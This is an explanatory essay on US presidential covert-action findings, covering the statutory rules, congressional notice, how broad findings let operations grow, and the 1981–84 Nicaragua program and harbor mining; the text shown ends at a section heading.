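# Broad presidential findings as standing authority for covert action, from counterterrorism to AI threats

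## What a presidential finding is and what makes one broad

A presidential finding is the US president's decision, normally written and signed, to authorize a covert action. Without one, no part of the government may carry out a covert action or spend money on it. Some findings authorize one task against one target. Others cover a whole field, such as counterterrorism, and officials can use them for years to run operations that nobody had in mind when the president signed. The law has no separate name for a broad finding of this kind, but "standing finding" is a convenient one.

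### Covert action, spying and open force

Congress first defined covert action by statute in 1991. The U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions* defines it as government activity to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad, where the government intends that its role "will not be apparent or acknowledged publicly". The Senate Intelligence Committee's 1991 report on the bill listed paramilitary operations, propaganda, political action and election support as things everyone already understood to be covert action. The event itself, such as a newspaper article or a bridge collapse, may be visible while its sponsor stays hidden.

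Spying, unlike covert action, needs no finding, because its primary purpose is to acquire intelligence. The CIA can receive documents from an official in a foreign ministry without a finding, but paying the same official to steer the ministry's decisions is covert action and requires one.

Military activity is harder to separate from covert action because soldiers also work in secret. Cumming's *Covert Action* (2008), a study for Congress, reports that James Clapper, then the Pentagon's intelligence chief, distinguished clandestine activities, which the government hides but can acknowledge if they are discovered, from covert actions, in which it does not acknowledge its role. The statute exempts "traditional military activities" but does not define them. The Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2023) uses the 1991 conference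 report's description of them as activities in which a United States military commander is in charge, hostilities are under way or expected, and the American role in the overall operation is open or will become so. The statute also exempts routine support for such operations. The Senate committee counted hiding weapons or renting a house before an acknowledged operation as routine, but not secret efforts to influence a third country's officials.

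The remaining exemptions cover traditional counterintelligence, the security of government programs, administrative activities, traditional diplomacy, law enforcement by law enforcement agencies, and routine support for other agencies' open work abroad. An activity that fits any of these exemptions does not need a finding.

The CIA carries out most covert action. Its rules on the subject, *AR 2-3 (U) Covert Action* (2017), cite Executive Order 12333, which has governed American intelligence since 1981. Under that order, no other agency may conduct covert action unless the president determines that the other agency is more likely to succeed. The armed forces may also conduct it during declared wars and during periods that a president has reported to Congress under the War Powers Resolution. The National Security Council, the president's committee of senior foreign policy and defense officials,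 may advise on covert action but may not conduct it.

### Why the president has to decide

For most of the Cold War, presidents deliberately kept their distance from covert operations. *Executive Secrets*, Daugherty's history of presidents and covert action, describes a standing arrangement under which the CIA could start cheap, low-risk programs without asking the White House, as long as they fit established policy. Only large or politically dangerous programs went to the president, and few people knew about those. If one was exposed, the president could deny having known about it.

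A Senate committee led by Frank Church investigated the CIA's covert action in 1975 and 1976. It counted more than 900 major projects and several thousand smaller ones between 1961 and 1975, according to L. Britt Snider's *The Agency and the Hill*, a CIA history of the agency's dealings with Congress. Nobody outside the CIA had reviewed three-quarters of them. The committee also examined plots to kill foreign leaders. It found no paper trail showing that Eisenhower or Kennedy had ordered an assassination, though the CIA had believed it was following the wishes of the highest levels of government. The committee wrote that the president is "ultimately accountable to the Congress and the American people" for intelligence activities, and a president who has signed an authorization cannot easily escape that accountability.

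The Hughes-Ryan Amendment of December 1974 barred the CIA from spending money on covert action unless the president found "that each such operation is important to the national security" and reported it to Congress. The CIA (1974) told President Ford in a letter that six committees would have to hear of every operation. Congress soon created an intelligence committee in each chamber, raising the number to eight, and in 1980 it cut the number to those two.

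Read literally, "each such operation" required the president to sign a finding for even a small payment to a friendly editor. Frank Carlucci, the CIA's deputy director, told the House committee in 1978 that the law had left the agency's covert action capability "moribund". Late that year, according to Snider's CIA history, both intelligence committees accepted a compromise. The president could sign "general" findings for routine, continuing, low-risk work with broad and uncontroversial purposes, such as helping other governments against terrorism or spreading propaganda against communism. Each general finding would come with a paper called a "Perspective", which detailed the kinds of activity the finding allowed. The president would still have to sign a "specific" finding for anything that carried high risk, needed large resources, or might harm the participants or embarrass the United States.

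Broad findings began as a convenience for minor operations and were accepted because the stakes were low. The law never made low stakes a requirement. The current statute does not distinguish between general and specific findings, and it does not bar the use of a general finding for dangerous operations.

The present statute came out of the Iran-Contra affair. Officials under President Reagan had secretly sold arms to Iran and used the proceeds to fund rebels in Nicaragua. Congress learned of the sales about ten months late, after a Lebanese newspaper reported them. Reagan responded in 1987 with a directive that required written findings and forbade retroactive ones. But Cumming points out that a president can revoke a directive without asking Congress, and Congress wanted the rules in a statute. President George H. W. Bush vetoed the first version in November 1990, partly over how soon a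 president must tell Congress about an operation begun without notice. The bill became law in August 1991, after what the Senate Intelligence Committee called "painstaking negotiations."

The 1991 act repealed Hughes-Ryan and extended the requirement from the CIA to the whole government. It also dropped the words "each such operation". The president must now approve "a covert action", which the act defines as "an activity or activities". One approved covert action can therefore consist of many separate operations, which is how the general findings of 1978 already worked.

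### What a finding must contain, and who hears of it

In every finding, the president must determine that the action is necessary to support "identifiable foreign policy objectives" and is important to national security. The finding must be in writing. In an emergency the president may decide orally, but someone must record the decision at once and turn it into a written finding within 48 hours. The Senate Intelligence Committee wanted findings in writing so that no subordinate could later claim an oral order that nobody else had heard.

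The finding must also name every department or agency that will fund the action or take a significant part in it. It must disclose whether the government expects to use outsiders, such as a foreign service or a private company, but it does not have to identify them. Under the CIA regulation, a finding must also set out the powers it grants and the policy objectives it serves.

A finding cannot approve a covert action after the fact, though the president has 48 hours to write up an emergency decision. It also cannot authorize a violation of the Constitution or any federal statute, though the Senate committee noted that some statutes do not apply to the CIA. And no covert action may be "intended to influence United States political processes, public opinion, policies, or media". Because this rule depends on intent, a false story planted in a foreign newspaper may appear in an American one without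 violating the rule, provided that nobody planted it for that purpose.

The statute does not require a finding to name a target, a country, a method or an end date. The nearest thing to a limit on breadth is the word "identifiable", which the Senate committee chose to prevent "an overly general or speculative statement of objectives". It is a weak limit, because an objective such as "preventing terrorist attacks on Americans" is identifiable but open-ended.

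Notice to Congress takes one of three forms under the U.S. Code:

- Ordinarily the president reports the finding in writing to both intelligence committees, as soon as possible after approving it and before the action begins.
- In "extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests" the president may tell only eight people: the leaders of both parties in each chamber and the senior member of each party on each committee. The other committee members must then receive a general description, and within 180 days the president must either give them access or explain again in writing to the eight why not.
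- If the president gives no prior notice at all, the committees must hear "in a timely fashion", with reasons for the delay. Bush promised in writing that this would normally mean a few days, while reserving a constitutional right to wait longer.

The committees can object to a finding but cannot veto it. Their main power is over funding. Congress ended the CIA's program in Angola in 1976 by cutting off the funds, and Daugherty reports that Presidents Carter, Reagan and Bush each withdrew findings after legislators complained.

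A finding is often followed by a memorandum of notification, a further presidential determination that changes the finding, cancels it, or records a significant new undertaking within it. The president must report the memorandum to Congress just like a finding. The CIA regulation lists the usual reasons for one, including new methods, more resources, different countries and higher risks. Despite its routine-sounding name, a memorandum can be important. The CIA later relied on one, dated 17 September 2001, as authority for secret detention.

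### Six dimensions of breadth

A finding can be broad in its objective, its target, its place, its means, the person who approves each operation, and its duration. Two invented findings on missile technology show the range. The first is narrow:

> The CIA may disable the guidance-testing equipment at one named factory in one named country to delay that country's new missile. It may use sabotage but may not endanger life. The president must approve the final plan. This authority ends after 180 days.

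The second is broad:

> The CIA may disrupt the spread of missile technology to governments and groups hostile to the United States. It may act in any foreign country and use any lawful means that its director considers suitable. The director may approve operations and delegate that power. This authority remains in force until a president withdraws it.

With the formal determinations and the list of agencies added, both would probably satisfy the statute.

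Under the narrow text, the CIA's job ends when the missile is either delayed or finished on time, but the broad text's job of disrupting the spread of missile technology has no end. The narrow text leaves no choice of target, whereas the broad text lets the CIA decide which governments and groups count as "hostile". The broad text also allows action in any foreign country, including friendly ones, rather than in just one. Its phrase "any lawful means" covers bribery of foreign officials, propaganda and computer sabotage, and leaves lawyers to decide whether it covers lethal force.

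The last two dimensions are who approves each operation and how long the authority lasts. Under the narrow finding, the plan goes back to the president before anything happens. Under the broad one, the CIA director or someone lower down approves each operation, and the president may not hear of it beforehand. Because the broad finding has no end date, a later president who never considered the original case for it can inherit the authority without signing anything.

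These dimensions vary independently. A finding might name a single person and permit any means against them, or cover the whole world and permit only radio broadcasts. In 1978 the committees accepted something close to the broadcast example. Operations can grow when a finding combines an open class of targets with forceful means, delegated approval and no end date.

### Four kinds of review

The president, the National Security Council, government lawyers and the intelligence committees each review covert action, at different times and with different questions. A broad finding can remove the need for one of them to review an operation separately while leaving another's review in place.

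Once the president delegates approval, the president no longer reviews individual operations. The only presidential decision behind an operation is then the original one, which the president made without knowing about that operation.

Under Executive Order 12333, the National Security Council must send the president a recommendation, including any dissents, on each proposed covert action, and must periodically review those already under way. According to Daugherty, a proposal in the Clinton years went through two review groups inside the CIA, then a working group that could draw on as many as thirteen agencies, then the deputies of the main departments, and then their heads. Existing programs went through the same process once a year. The process was thorough, but it reviewed each program as a whole. If officials treat a new operation as part of a program the president has already approved,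 it may receive only the periodic review. The president can also enlarge, shrink or abolish at will any review groups that the executive order doesn't require.

Lawyers usually still review operations carried out under a broad finding. In Daugherty's account, a CIA lawyer works full time inside each operating unit, and lawyers take part at every stage. For an operation under an existing finding, the lawyer has to ask whether the finding covers it and whether any other law forbids it. The wording of the finding largely settles the first question. A lawyer who would stop a plan to sabotage a second factory under the narrow missile text would allow it under the broad text, even after an equally careful review.

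Congress retains some review under a broad finding. The committees receive the finding, and the statute entitles them to be kept "fully and currently informed" afterwards. Daugherty reports annual and quarterly reviews of every program, and hundreds of briefings a year on request. Much of this review happens after an operation has begun, when objections have less effect.

Daugherty concludes that since the Reagan years these procedures have left no possibility of a "rogue" CIA operation. He may well be right, but a broad finding raises a different worry. The second factory would not be a rogue operation, because the president would have authorized it, but that authorization would be years old and written in general terms.

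Outsiders can seldom check any of this against the documents, because the text of most findings remains secret. The Congressional Research Service (2018) describes intelligence programs of this kind as "classified and shielded from the public". Public accounts rest on declassified fragments, official inquiries and journalists' reporting, so they can describe what the CIA did under a finding without showing which words its officers relied on. When the CIA released a copy of its covert action regulation in 2021, it blacked out the pages on how it reviews proposed and approved findings.

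## What the law requires when operations grow under an existing finding

When the CIA plans an operation that nobody foresaw when the president signed the finding, lawyers have to decide whether the finding already covers it. If it does not, the president must widen the finding or sign a new one before anyone acts. Even if it does, the president may still have to tell Congress. Both rules come from section 503 of the National Security Act of 1947 (50 U.S.C. § 3093). Presidents have added their own rules in classified directives, and one from January 1993 is now public.

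### What "identifiable" rules out

Any later operation has to serve the objectives in the president's original finding, so their wording can matter for years. Section 503 requires these objectives to be "identifiable". The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Authorizing Appropriations for Fiscal Year 1991 for the Intelligence Activities* (1991), also known as Senate Report 102-85, shows that the committee wanted to prevent vague wording. It also wanted officials to work out which foreign policy interests an action would serve before the president approved it, so that they could not invent them afterwards.

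The word probably rules out a finding whose only stated purpose is to advance American interests, but not much else. Elsewhere in the same report, the committee explained that it had left foreign policy objectives out of the definition of covert action because American foreign policy interests are so broad that any covert operation abroad is likely to support some objective. If so, officers will rarely have trouble connecting a new operation to an old finding.

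The committee expected its successors to routinely ask for an analysis of the objectives behind each finding. But section 503 gives nobody outside the executive branch the power to reject a finding as too vague. It also does not require anyone to repeat the analysis later, so a program in its tenth year can rest on objectives that legislators examined only once, when they received the finding.

### Changes of scope and activities within it

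Section 503(d) requires the president to ensure that the intelligence committees receive written notice of any "significant change" in a covert action that the president has already approved, and of any "significant undertaking" under an existing finding. The rule arose from a 1984 dispute over the CIA's mining of Nicaraguan harbors.

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's 1991 report distinguishes a significant change from a significant undertaking. A significant change occurs when the president widens a finding to authorize additional activities. A significant undertaking occurs when the president authorizes an important activity that the finding already permitted. Adding a second factory to the narrow missile finding described earlier would change its scope. Under the broad missile finding, wrecking the second factory would at most be a significant undertaking, because that finding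 already allows action against hostile missile programs in any country. Whether Congress hears of the plan in advance would then depend on whether the operation counts as "significant".

Even a broad finding sometimes needs amending. The committee expected an amending document, approved in the same way as the original, whenever a president brings in an agency that the finding does not name. It did not expect one for small favors between agencies, such as refueling an aircraft or lending a secure communications system. A president can avoid later amendments by naming many agencies at the start. The rule on outsiders is looser. A finding that mentions outside help does not have to identify the helpers, so it may already cover a partner who joins five years later.

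In 2014, Congress also began requiring the president to have a written plan for responding to leaks about each type of activity in a covert action. If the CIA takes up computer sabotage under an old finding, the president must have a plan that covers it. Section 503 does not require the president to send that plan to Congress.

### When the president has delegated approval

In both of the committee's explanations, the president gives the authorization. A broad finding may leave that to the CIA director, and it is then unclear whether an important operation that the director approves alone requires notice to Congress.

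Arguably, the director's approval does not by itself require notice under section 503(d). The committee wrote that a significant undertaking occurs "when the President authorizes a significant activity", and the director's approval does not fit those words. The CIA's *AR 2-3 Covert Action* (2017) also supports this reading. It defines a memorandum of notification as a determination by the president and says that notice under section 503(d) takes this form "in most cases", so there is normally no memorandum to send if the president has not made a decision.

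The better reading is probably that Congress should still receive notice. Section 503(d) refers to any significant undertaking under a finding and does not mention who approved it. The committee made the president personally responsible for reporting significant changes and expected presidents to do so through policies for the whole executive branch. Such policies would have little purpose if only the president's own decisions required notice. The words "in most cases" in the CIA regulation also imply that the agency sometimes gives notice without a presidential memorandum.

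Even so, delegation weakens the rule in practice. The president cannot judge the importance of an operation without knowing about it, so someone at the CIA, possibly the person who proposed it, must first recognize it as important and refer it upward.

A separate rule partly fills this gap by requiring agency heads to keep the committees "fully and currently informed" of all covert actions, including significant failures, no matter who approved them. But this duty is subject to "due regard" for protecting sensitive sources and methods, and it does not expressly require notice before an operation begins. Older law required reports of any "significant anticipated intelligence activity". In 1991 the committee left that phrase out of the covert action reporting duty because it thought the rules on new findings and significant changes made it redundant. The phrase survives in a general duty elsewhere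 in the act, but the committee wrote that section 503 sets the specific terms of that duty for covert action. The argument therefore still depends on what counts as a significant undertaking.

The CIA has publicly described how it might run a program with delegated decisions. Stephen Preston, then its general counsel, outlined a hypothetical covert program involving lethal force in a speech (full text in Wittes 2012, *Remarks of CIA General Counsel Stephen Preston at Harvard Law School*). The president's finding would probably set specific limits on the use of force, and "senior-level decision-making" would then link each action to the imminent threat that justified the program. Preston did not say that the president would make those decisions.

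Lawyers at the CIA and the National Security Council would check that the program had authority to act and that its actions complied with American law and international law principles. Congress would receive written and spoken briefings, some periodic and some about particular events, with some for members and others for staff. But a spoken briefing to staff after an operation cannot replace the written notice that section 503(d) normally requires beforehand, and Preston did not say which actions would get prior written notice and which would get only a later spoken briefing.

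### The six factors of 2010

Until 2010 the statute did not explain what made an undertaking significant. Cumming (2011), in *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications*, describes the changes that Congress made that year. The president must now consider whether the activity:

- involves a significant risk of loss of life
- requires an expansion of existing authorities, including those for research, development or operations
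- uses significant funds or other resources
- requires a notice to Congress under section 504 of the act, which deals with funding
- carries a serious danger of exposing intelligence sources or methods
- could foreseeably do serious harm to diplomatic relations if it leaked

A broad finding weakens the factor on existing authorities more than it weakens the others, because officials measure an expansion against what the finding already allows. Bribing an engineer in a second country would need new authority under the narrow missile finding but not under the broad one. When a president authorizes more on the first day, this factor will favor notice less often.

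A broad finding can also weaken the section 504 factor, though less directly. That section requires notice when the CIA draws on its Reserve for Contingencies, a fund for unplanned needs, or when an agency spends money that Congress authorized for a different activity. A new operation that depends on either source requires notice however the president worded the finding. But if Congress already funds a standing program each year, the CIA can often pay for new operations from that program's budget.

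The remaining factors depend on the facts of the operation. A vague finding does no more than a detailed one to reduce the risk that a raid will kill people, the anger of an ally that discovers sabotage on its territory, or the cost of a program. These factors are the main protection that section 503(d) offers against a broad finding.

The statute's criteria work less well when operations grow in small steps. The statute refers to "the activity" but does not specify whether officials should weigh each operation alone or add similar ones together. Twenty cheap computer intrusions might each look minor but look significant as a single program.

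The statute requires the president only to "consider" the six factors. It does not provide that any one of them, or even all six, makes an undertaking significant. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's report on the bill, *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2010* (2010), adds that the president should consider them "among other relevant factors", which allows the president to weigh reasons against notice as well as for it.

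The mild wording resulted from negotiations over notice to Congress. The House committee wanted the intelligence committees, not the president, to decide when only a few members should be told about a covert action. The White House threatened a veto over this in July 2009, and in March 2010 its budget office repeated the threat over notification rules still in the bills. Three months of talks produced a text the administration accepted.

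The Senate committee then played down the result. According to its report, the new notification provisions meant only that procedures, findings and reasons had to be in writing and that Congress would receive information on legality. The provisions did not alter the "fundamental compact" between the two branches. That summary leaves out the six factors, although the same section of the report lists them. The factors still have some force, because a White House lawyer who advised against notifying Congress of an operation likely to kill people would have to explain how the president had weighed that risk.

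### Notice without consent

The notice rules do not require committee approval before a change or an undertaking goes ahead, just as they do not require it for a new finding. The 1991 act kept this provision from older law.

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence described the purpose of notice in 1991 as letting the committees advise the president. The public cannot debate a secret operation, so the committees' advice has to take its place. A president who waits until the last moment to give notice defeats that purpose. The president can report a change or an undertaking in the same restricted ways as a new finding, including to eight members of Congress alone.

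Since 2010, the committees have been able to demand the legal basis for a covert action. The 2010 bill also required the head of each intelligence agency to certify every year that the agency had complied with the reporting rules. These measures are most useful to members who already suspect something, because a committee is unlikely to ask for the legal basis of an operation it has never heard of.

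### The 1993 directive and its cancellation rule

On 19 January 1993, his last full day in office, President George H. W. Bush issued stricter rules for the executive branch. *National Security Directive 79* (1993) replaced Reagan's 1987 directive and brought the procedures into line with the 1991 act.

Under the directive, officials had to submit a new memorandum of notification for the president's approval whenever they proposed a substantial change in a covert action's means, level of resources, or level of activity. They also had to submit one after a significant change in the operating conditions, the countries significantly engaged, or the risks.

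The directive set a more demanding test than a change of scope because officials had to look at what the CIA was actually doing rather than at what the finding allows. The difference matters most for broad findings. If a finding permits action in any country, moving from one country to the next does not change its scope, but the move could still require the president's signature under the directive.

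Each memorandum went through the same process as a new finding. The Deputies Committee, made up of senior officials from the State, Defense and Justice departments, the CIA, the military and the White House, normally reviewed it first. The members of the National Security Council then gave the president their comments and any dissents. An accompanying statement had to set out the goals, actions, resources, participants and risks. A memorandum could serve only the objectives of an earlier finding, so a new objective required a new finding.

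The directive also required the Deputies Committee to review every covert action at least once a year. The committee asked whether the action still fitted its purpose and current policy, whether it was working, whether it complied with the law, and whether it had enough resources and security. It then recommended that the president reaffirm, revise or terminate each finding. The National Security Council carried out its own yearly review and made recommendations. A finding lapsed, along with its memoranda and all authority under them, unless the president directed otherwise or approved its continuation in writing within 30 days after that review ended.

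Under this rule, the authority would end if the president did nothing, whereas under the statute alone it continues. The directive therefore made old findings harder to keep in force, but it had weak points. The 30 days started only when the council finished its review, so they would never start if the review was never finished. Cancellation also required someone to send "appropriate notice" to the head of the agency. The words "or otherwise directs" had no stated limit, and a president might have used them to exempt a finding permanently. Renewal applied to the finding as a whole, so a president could sign it every year without approving, or even reading about, each operation under it.

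It is unclear whether the cancellation rule still exists. The CIA still cited the directive as an authority for its covert action regulation in February 2017, 24 years after Bush approved it. But the agency blacked out its review procedures and the authority listed immediately after the directive, which might be a later directive that changed the 1993 rules or something unrelated. The readable pages mention only the "periodic review" that Executive Order 12333 requires, with no yearly deadline or automatic cancellation. Any later president could have changed the rule in secret, which would be harder if it were in the statute.

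The rules may have loosened between 1993 and 2017, judging by one difference in the released text. The 1993 directive stated that officials "shall" submit a memorandum when means, resources, countries or risks change enough, while the 2017 regulation states that the president "may" issue one for those reasons. The regulation still requires a memorandum to modify a finding in light of significantly changed circumstances, or to cancel it. The change could be careless drafting, since it appears in a definition and the detailed procedures are secret. If the CIA intended the change, officials gained discretion over memoranda that the directive had made mandatory.

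### One new operation under the two missile findings

Suppose that 90 days after the president signs the finding, the CIA learns that an engineering firm in an allied country is building new guidance-testing equipment for the hostile country's missile factory. An engineer at the firm already spies for the CIA. Officers propose to pay the engineer to plant a hidden fault so that the equipment approves defective guidance systems. The plan costs $300,000, which the program's existing budget can cover. A missile with faulty guidance might hit a town, though the officers think this unlikely.

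The CIA cannot go ahead under the narrow finding, which covers one factory in one country and forbids endangering life. Officers may study the plan, because the 1991 Senate report allows planning and intelligence gathering before approval. But they may not pay the engineer to plant the fault until the president widens the finding through a memorandum. A memorandum would be enough because the objective of delaying that country's missile stays the same.

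If the 1993 procedures still apply, the Deputies Committee would review the plan before the president saw it, and its State Department member would probably ask what happens if the ally finds out. The intelligence committees, or at least the eight congressional leaders, would normally receive written notice before the operation began. The president could proceed even if they objected.

The narrow finding has a 180-day limit, so its authority will end if the review takes more than another 90 days. If impatient officers have already paid for the sabotage, the president cannot approve it after the fact, because the statute bars retroactive findings. The CIA regulation generally applies the same conditions to memoranda.

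Under the broad finding, the CIA's lawyer would conclude that the objective, the country and probably the method are all covered, so the scope does not change and the director can approve the plan. The lawyer would then have to consider whether the plan is a significant undertaking. Three of the six factors weigh against notice, because the plan is cheap and needs no new authority or special funding. The possible deaths, the danger of exposing the engineer and the damage to relations with an ally weigh in favor of it.

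The diplomatic risk is the hardest to dismiss because the statute requires officials to assume the operation will be disclosed and to consider the damage that would follow, even if they argue that the ally will never find out. A president who took that seriously would probably notify the committees. But the president may never see the plan, and the director might accept a lawyer's advice that the operation is routine. Under the 1993 directive, the plan could still reach the president, because a first operation in an allied country looks like a significant change in the countries engaged and the risks. That depends on whether the directive remains in force and on how the CIA reads the word "may" in its own regulation.

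Suppose the operation succeeds and the CIA wants to repeat it at three more firms in the same country. If the president's memorandum under the narrow finding named only the first firm, the CIA would need further approval for the others. Under the broad finding, the fourth operation would involve the same country and method and cost little more. Officials could reasonably conclude that nothing significant had changed since the third, even though the ally would now have four acts of sabotage to discover.

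## The 1981 Nicaragua finding and the mining of harbors

On 1 December 1981, President Reagan signed a finding authorizing the CIA to support paramilitary operations against Nicaragua. The Sandinistas, a left-wing movement with Cuban backing, had governed the country since 1979. CIA director William Casey told Congress that the main aim was to stop weapons from reaching rebels in nearby El Salvador. By early 1984, under a revised finding, the CIA was supporting a rebel army of several thousand and mining Nicaragua's harbors. Barry Goldwater, the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, complained that he had debated the program's funding on the Senate floor without knowing about the mines.

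### The wording of the 1981 finding

The declassified text fits on one page. In *Finding Pursuant to Section 662 of The Foreign Assistance Act of 1961*, Reagan (1981) gave the operation's scope as "Central America" and said its purpose was to "support and conduct" paramilitary operations against Nicaragua. Government censors blacked out words before "paramilitary" and "Nicaragua", and everything after "Nicaragua". The legible part sets no limit on money, numbers or time.

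The words missing before "Nicaragua" probably described the target more precisely. US Foreign Policy Perspective's *Nicaragua 1982-88* describes a program that Reagan approved in late 1981 for operations against Cubans in Nicaragua and against the "Cuban-Sandinista support infrastructure" there and in nearby countries. The finding may have used similar language. But the same history quotes the finding as intended "to facilitate" a new regime in Nicaragua. If that is accurate, the CIA had authority from the start to do much more than block arms shipments, and Casey's omissions in his briefings mattered as much as the breadth of the finding.

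Brief, open wording was normal at the time, and the intelligence committees had accepted general findings for minor operations since 1978. The State Department's *Presidential Finding* reproduces a Carter-era finding that let the CIA "encourage, support and train appropriate elements" in Honduras, alone or with other countries. Reagan also signed counterterrorism findings that allowed a broad range of means. According to unnamed sources in the Los Angeles Times' *CIA Reportedly Got ‘License to Kill’ Terrorists*, officials wanted to be able to carry out preemptive operations that might kill people, such as blowing up a terrorist hideout in Beirut. One source said the drafters chose the language to "circumvent the assassination ban" in Reagan's executive order.

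The Nicaragua program began with a finding and $19 million to support and train 500 men, according to *From consensus to fracture*, an academic study of these years. Casey described a limited program to the committees and left out the CIA's wider plans, although the national security adviser, Richard Allen, had told Reagan that the "ultimate goal" was to "liberate Nicaragua". Only the House committee had questions, and Casey's answers did not persuade it. According to a legal analysis held at the Reagan Library, the committee's Democratic chairman, Edward Boland, wrote to Casey that month with concerns about the size and tactics of the force, whether the United States would control it, and whether it might set off clashes between Nicaragua and Honduras.

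### From 500 fighters to 7,000

The force outgrew Casey's description within weeks. In February 1982 Dewey Clarridge, whom Casey had put in charge of Latin American operations, told the committees that it already had 1,100 men. It grew to 4,000 to 5,000 by January 1983 and about 7,000 later that year, fourteen times the original figure. Leaders of these rebels, the Contras, said openly that they meant to overthrow the Sandinistas.

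Officials argued about whether the finding still covered the program. In April 1982 Edén Pastora, a former Sandinista commander, formed a new rebel group that insisted on fighting in the south of Nicaragua. El Salvador lies to the north, so helping Pastora could do little to stop arms from reaching it. *Iran-Contra Affair* (1987), the report of the congressional investigation, describes the argument. Casey's deputy, Admiral Bobby Inman, believed the finding did not authorize support for Pastora. Donald Gregg, who handled covert action on the National Security Council staff, agreed. He read the finding as aimed at Cubans in Nicaragua rather than at Sandinista troops, and in July he drafted a new one. Vice Admiral John Poindexter, a military adviser at the White House, replied in a handwritten note that "the earlier Finding covers it".

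Reagan never approved Gregg's draft, Inman retired, and the CIA supported Pastora under the 1981 finding. Inman and Gregg could object but could not stop Casey, who had a respectable argument because the finding approved "paramilitary operations" in "Central America". According to *From consensus to fracture*, the CIA told the intelligence committees that it was only talking to all the anti-Sandinista groups.

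### The finding of September 1983

After *Newsweek* described the operation in detail in November 1982, Representative Tom Harkin proposed banning all money for military activity in or against Nicaragua. Boland offered a milder amendment, which the House passed 411 to 0. It barred the CIA and the Defense Department from supporting armed groups "for the purpose of overthrowing the Government of Nicaragua" or of provoking fighting between Nicaragua and Honduras. The administration accepted the amendment, saying its own purpose was to stop arms shipments, although the Contras had a different purpose and could use the same rifles for either.

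In January 1983 Senator Patrick Leahy visited Central America to see the program for himself. According to the *Report of the Select Committee on Intelligence, United States Senate* (1985), his visit and later briefings showed that the program was "growing beyond that which the Committee had initially understood" and that the administration was unsure of its own objectives. In May the committee refused to approve more money until Reagan set out those objectives in a new finding. In July the House voted 228 to 195 to end the program. Its bill offered Central American governments $80 million to stop the arms traffic themselves, which would have met the administration's stated goal without the Contras.

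Casey brought the Senate committee a draft finding on 3 August. Members told him that it was too broad and ambitious, and he had it revised. Reagan signed the revised finding on 19 September 1983, and the committee heard about it the next day. *Iran-Contra Affair* describes the new finding as broadening the objectives and restricting the means. It kept the old aims of curbing Cuban support and stopping arms, and added the aim of pressing the Sandinistas to negotiate a treaty with nearby countries. Congress would not accept paramilitary operations by Americans, so the administration promised to work only through people from third countries. Casey told Reagan that the "new Finding no longer lets us engage in PM [paramilitary operations]".

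The treaty objective did little to limit the war. The administration insisted that any treaty include free elections, which Reagan believed the Sandinistas would lose. The Sandinistas would therefore agree only if they faced military defeat, so officials could describe almost any damaging attack as pressure to negotiate.

### The mining and the argument over notice

In December 1983 Congress capped spending on the Contras at $24 million. Both Congress and the administration knew the money would run out before the end of the fiscal year. An interagency group advised Reagan to "bring the Nicaragua situation to a head in 1984", since more money might never come. On 6 January he and his advisers agreed to step up the program. The CIA's operation laid three magnetic mines in Sandino harbor the next day and more at Corinto on 29 February. The mining damaged nine vessels in three ports, according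 to the Levin Center's *Portraits in Oversight Iran Contra Affair* (2022).

Reagan made these decisions himself. Lieutenant Colonel Oliver North of the National Security Council staff prepared memoranda for the president on every significant operation and some minor ones. In November 1983, for example, Reagan approved another 3,000 weapons for the Contras. North often wrote that the proposed actions fell within the September finding. As long as the White House accepted that view, it had no reason to amend the finding, so no amendment went to Congress.

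The American role in the mining became public in early April 1984. On 12 April Casey told CIA employees in a bulletin that the agency had "fully met all statutory requirements" for notifying the committees. The same day Robert McFarlane, by then the national security adviser, said that the committees had received "every important detail". Daniel Patrick Moynihan disagreed and announced that he would resign as the Senate committee's Democratic vice chairman. He said that the committee was told of the mining on 8 March in only one "singularly obscure" sentence during a two-hour meeting, and in much the same sentence on 13 March. Goldwater told Casey that "this is no way to run a railroad". But Senator Jake Garn, another Republican on the committee, did not accept that Casey had failed to notify it.

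The CIA's own dates weaken its case, since even full briefings on those dates would have come too late to count as prior notice. According to the bulletin, as Moynihan cited it, the House committee first heard of the mining on 31 January, more than three weeks after the first mines were laid, and the Senate committee heard eight days after the mining of Corinto.

The law at the time required prior notice of "any significant anticipated intelligence activity", and every new covert action operation automatically counted as one. Goldwater applied that rule to the mining. The CIA could argue that the mining was only one more tactic in an operation Congress had known about since 1981. The administration did not rely on the law's exceptions for sensitive cases, so the dispute was about whether a major step within an existing program needed its own notice.

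Casey gave the Senate committee his first formal account of the mining on 10 April, with most of the Senate present. That day the Senate voted 84 to 12 for a resolution opposing any spending on mining Nicaragua's waters. On 26 April Casey met the committee again and "apologize[d] profoundly". He agreed that the committee had not received adequate and timely information, and Moynihan withdrew his resignation.

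### Casey's agreement with the Senate committee

On 6 June 1984 Casey, with Reagan's approval, signed written procedures with Goldwater and Moynihan. As the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence described them, the main change was that an activity within an existing program could itself require prior notice. It would do so if it was significant because of:

- its political sensitivity
- its potential for adverse consequences
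- its effect on the scope of the program
- the involvement of American personnel
- approval by the president, or by anyone above the level that routine activities required

The mining would have qualified on several of these grounds, including Reagan's approval. For each program, the committee would also tell Casey what other kinds of activity it wanted to hear about in advance, and Casey would separately notify it of anything he thought belonged in that group. He agreed to supply specified written material with each new finding, regular reports on each operation, and a full yearly briefing on all of them. The committee held the first yearly briefing that September.

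The two sides soon had to add to the agreement because Goldwater and Moynihan found that delays could still leave the committee uninformed when an important activity began, even if nobody meant to withhold anything. Casey then accepted specific time intervals for giving notice. But only Casey and the Senate committee's leaders had signed the procedures, and Congress did not put a rule on significant undertakings into law until 1991.

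Reagan's March 1986 decision to send American Stinger antiaircraft missiles to Afghan fighters tested the new approach. He approved the missiles under a finding that Carter had signed in January 1980, according to Snider's CIA history. That finding let the CIA arm the fighters against Soviet troops, using Soviet-made weapons to hide the American role. Under Reagan the program grew to $60 million a year by 1984 and $250 million in 1985, and its aim became to drive the Soviets out. The agency had at first objected that Stingers would make American involvement impossible to deny and might provoke Soviet retaliation.

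Under the 1984 criteria, supplying the Stingers clearly called for prior notice. Casey briefed only each committee's leaders and staff director, two days after Reagan had decided. The late notice caused no crisis because the committees supported the Afghan war. They had already discussed the idea for a year, and according to CIA records neither held a hearing afterwards.

### Why the 1983 revision did not prevent the mining

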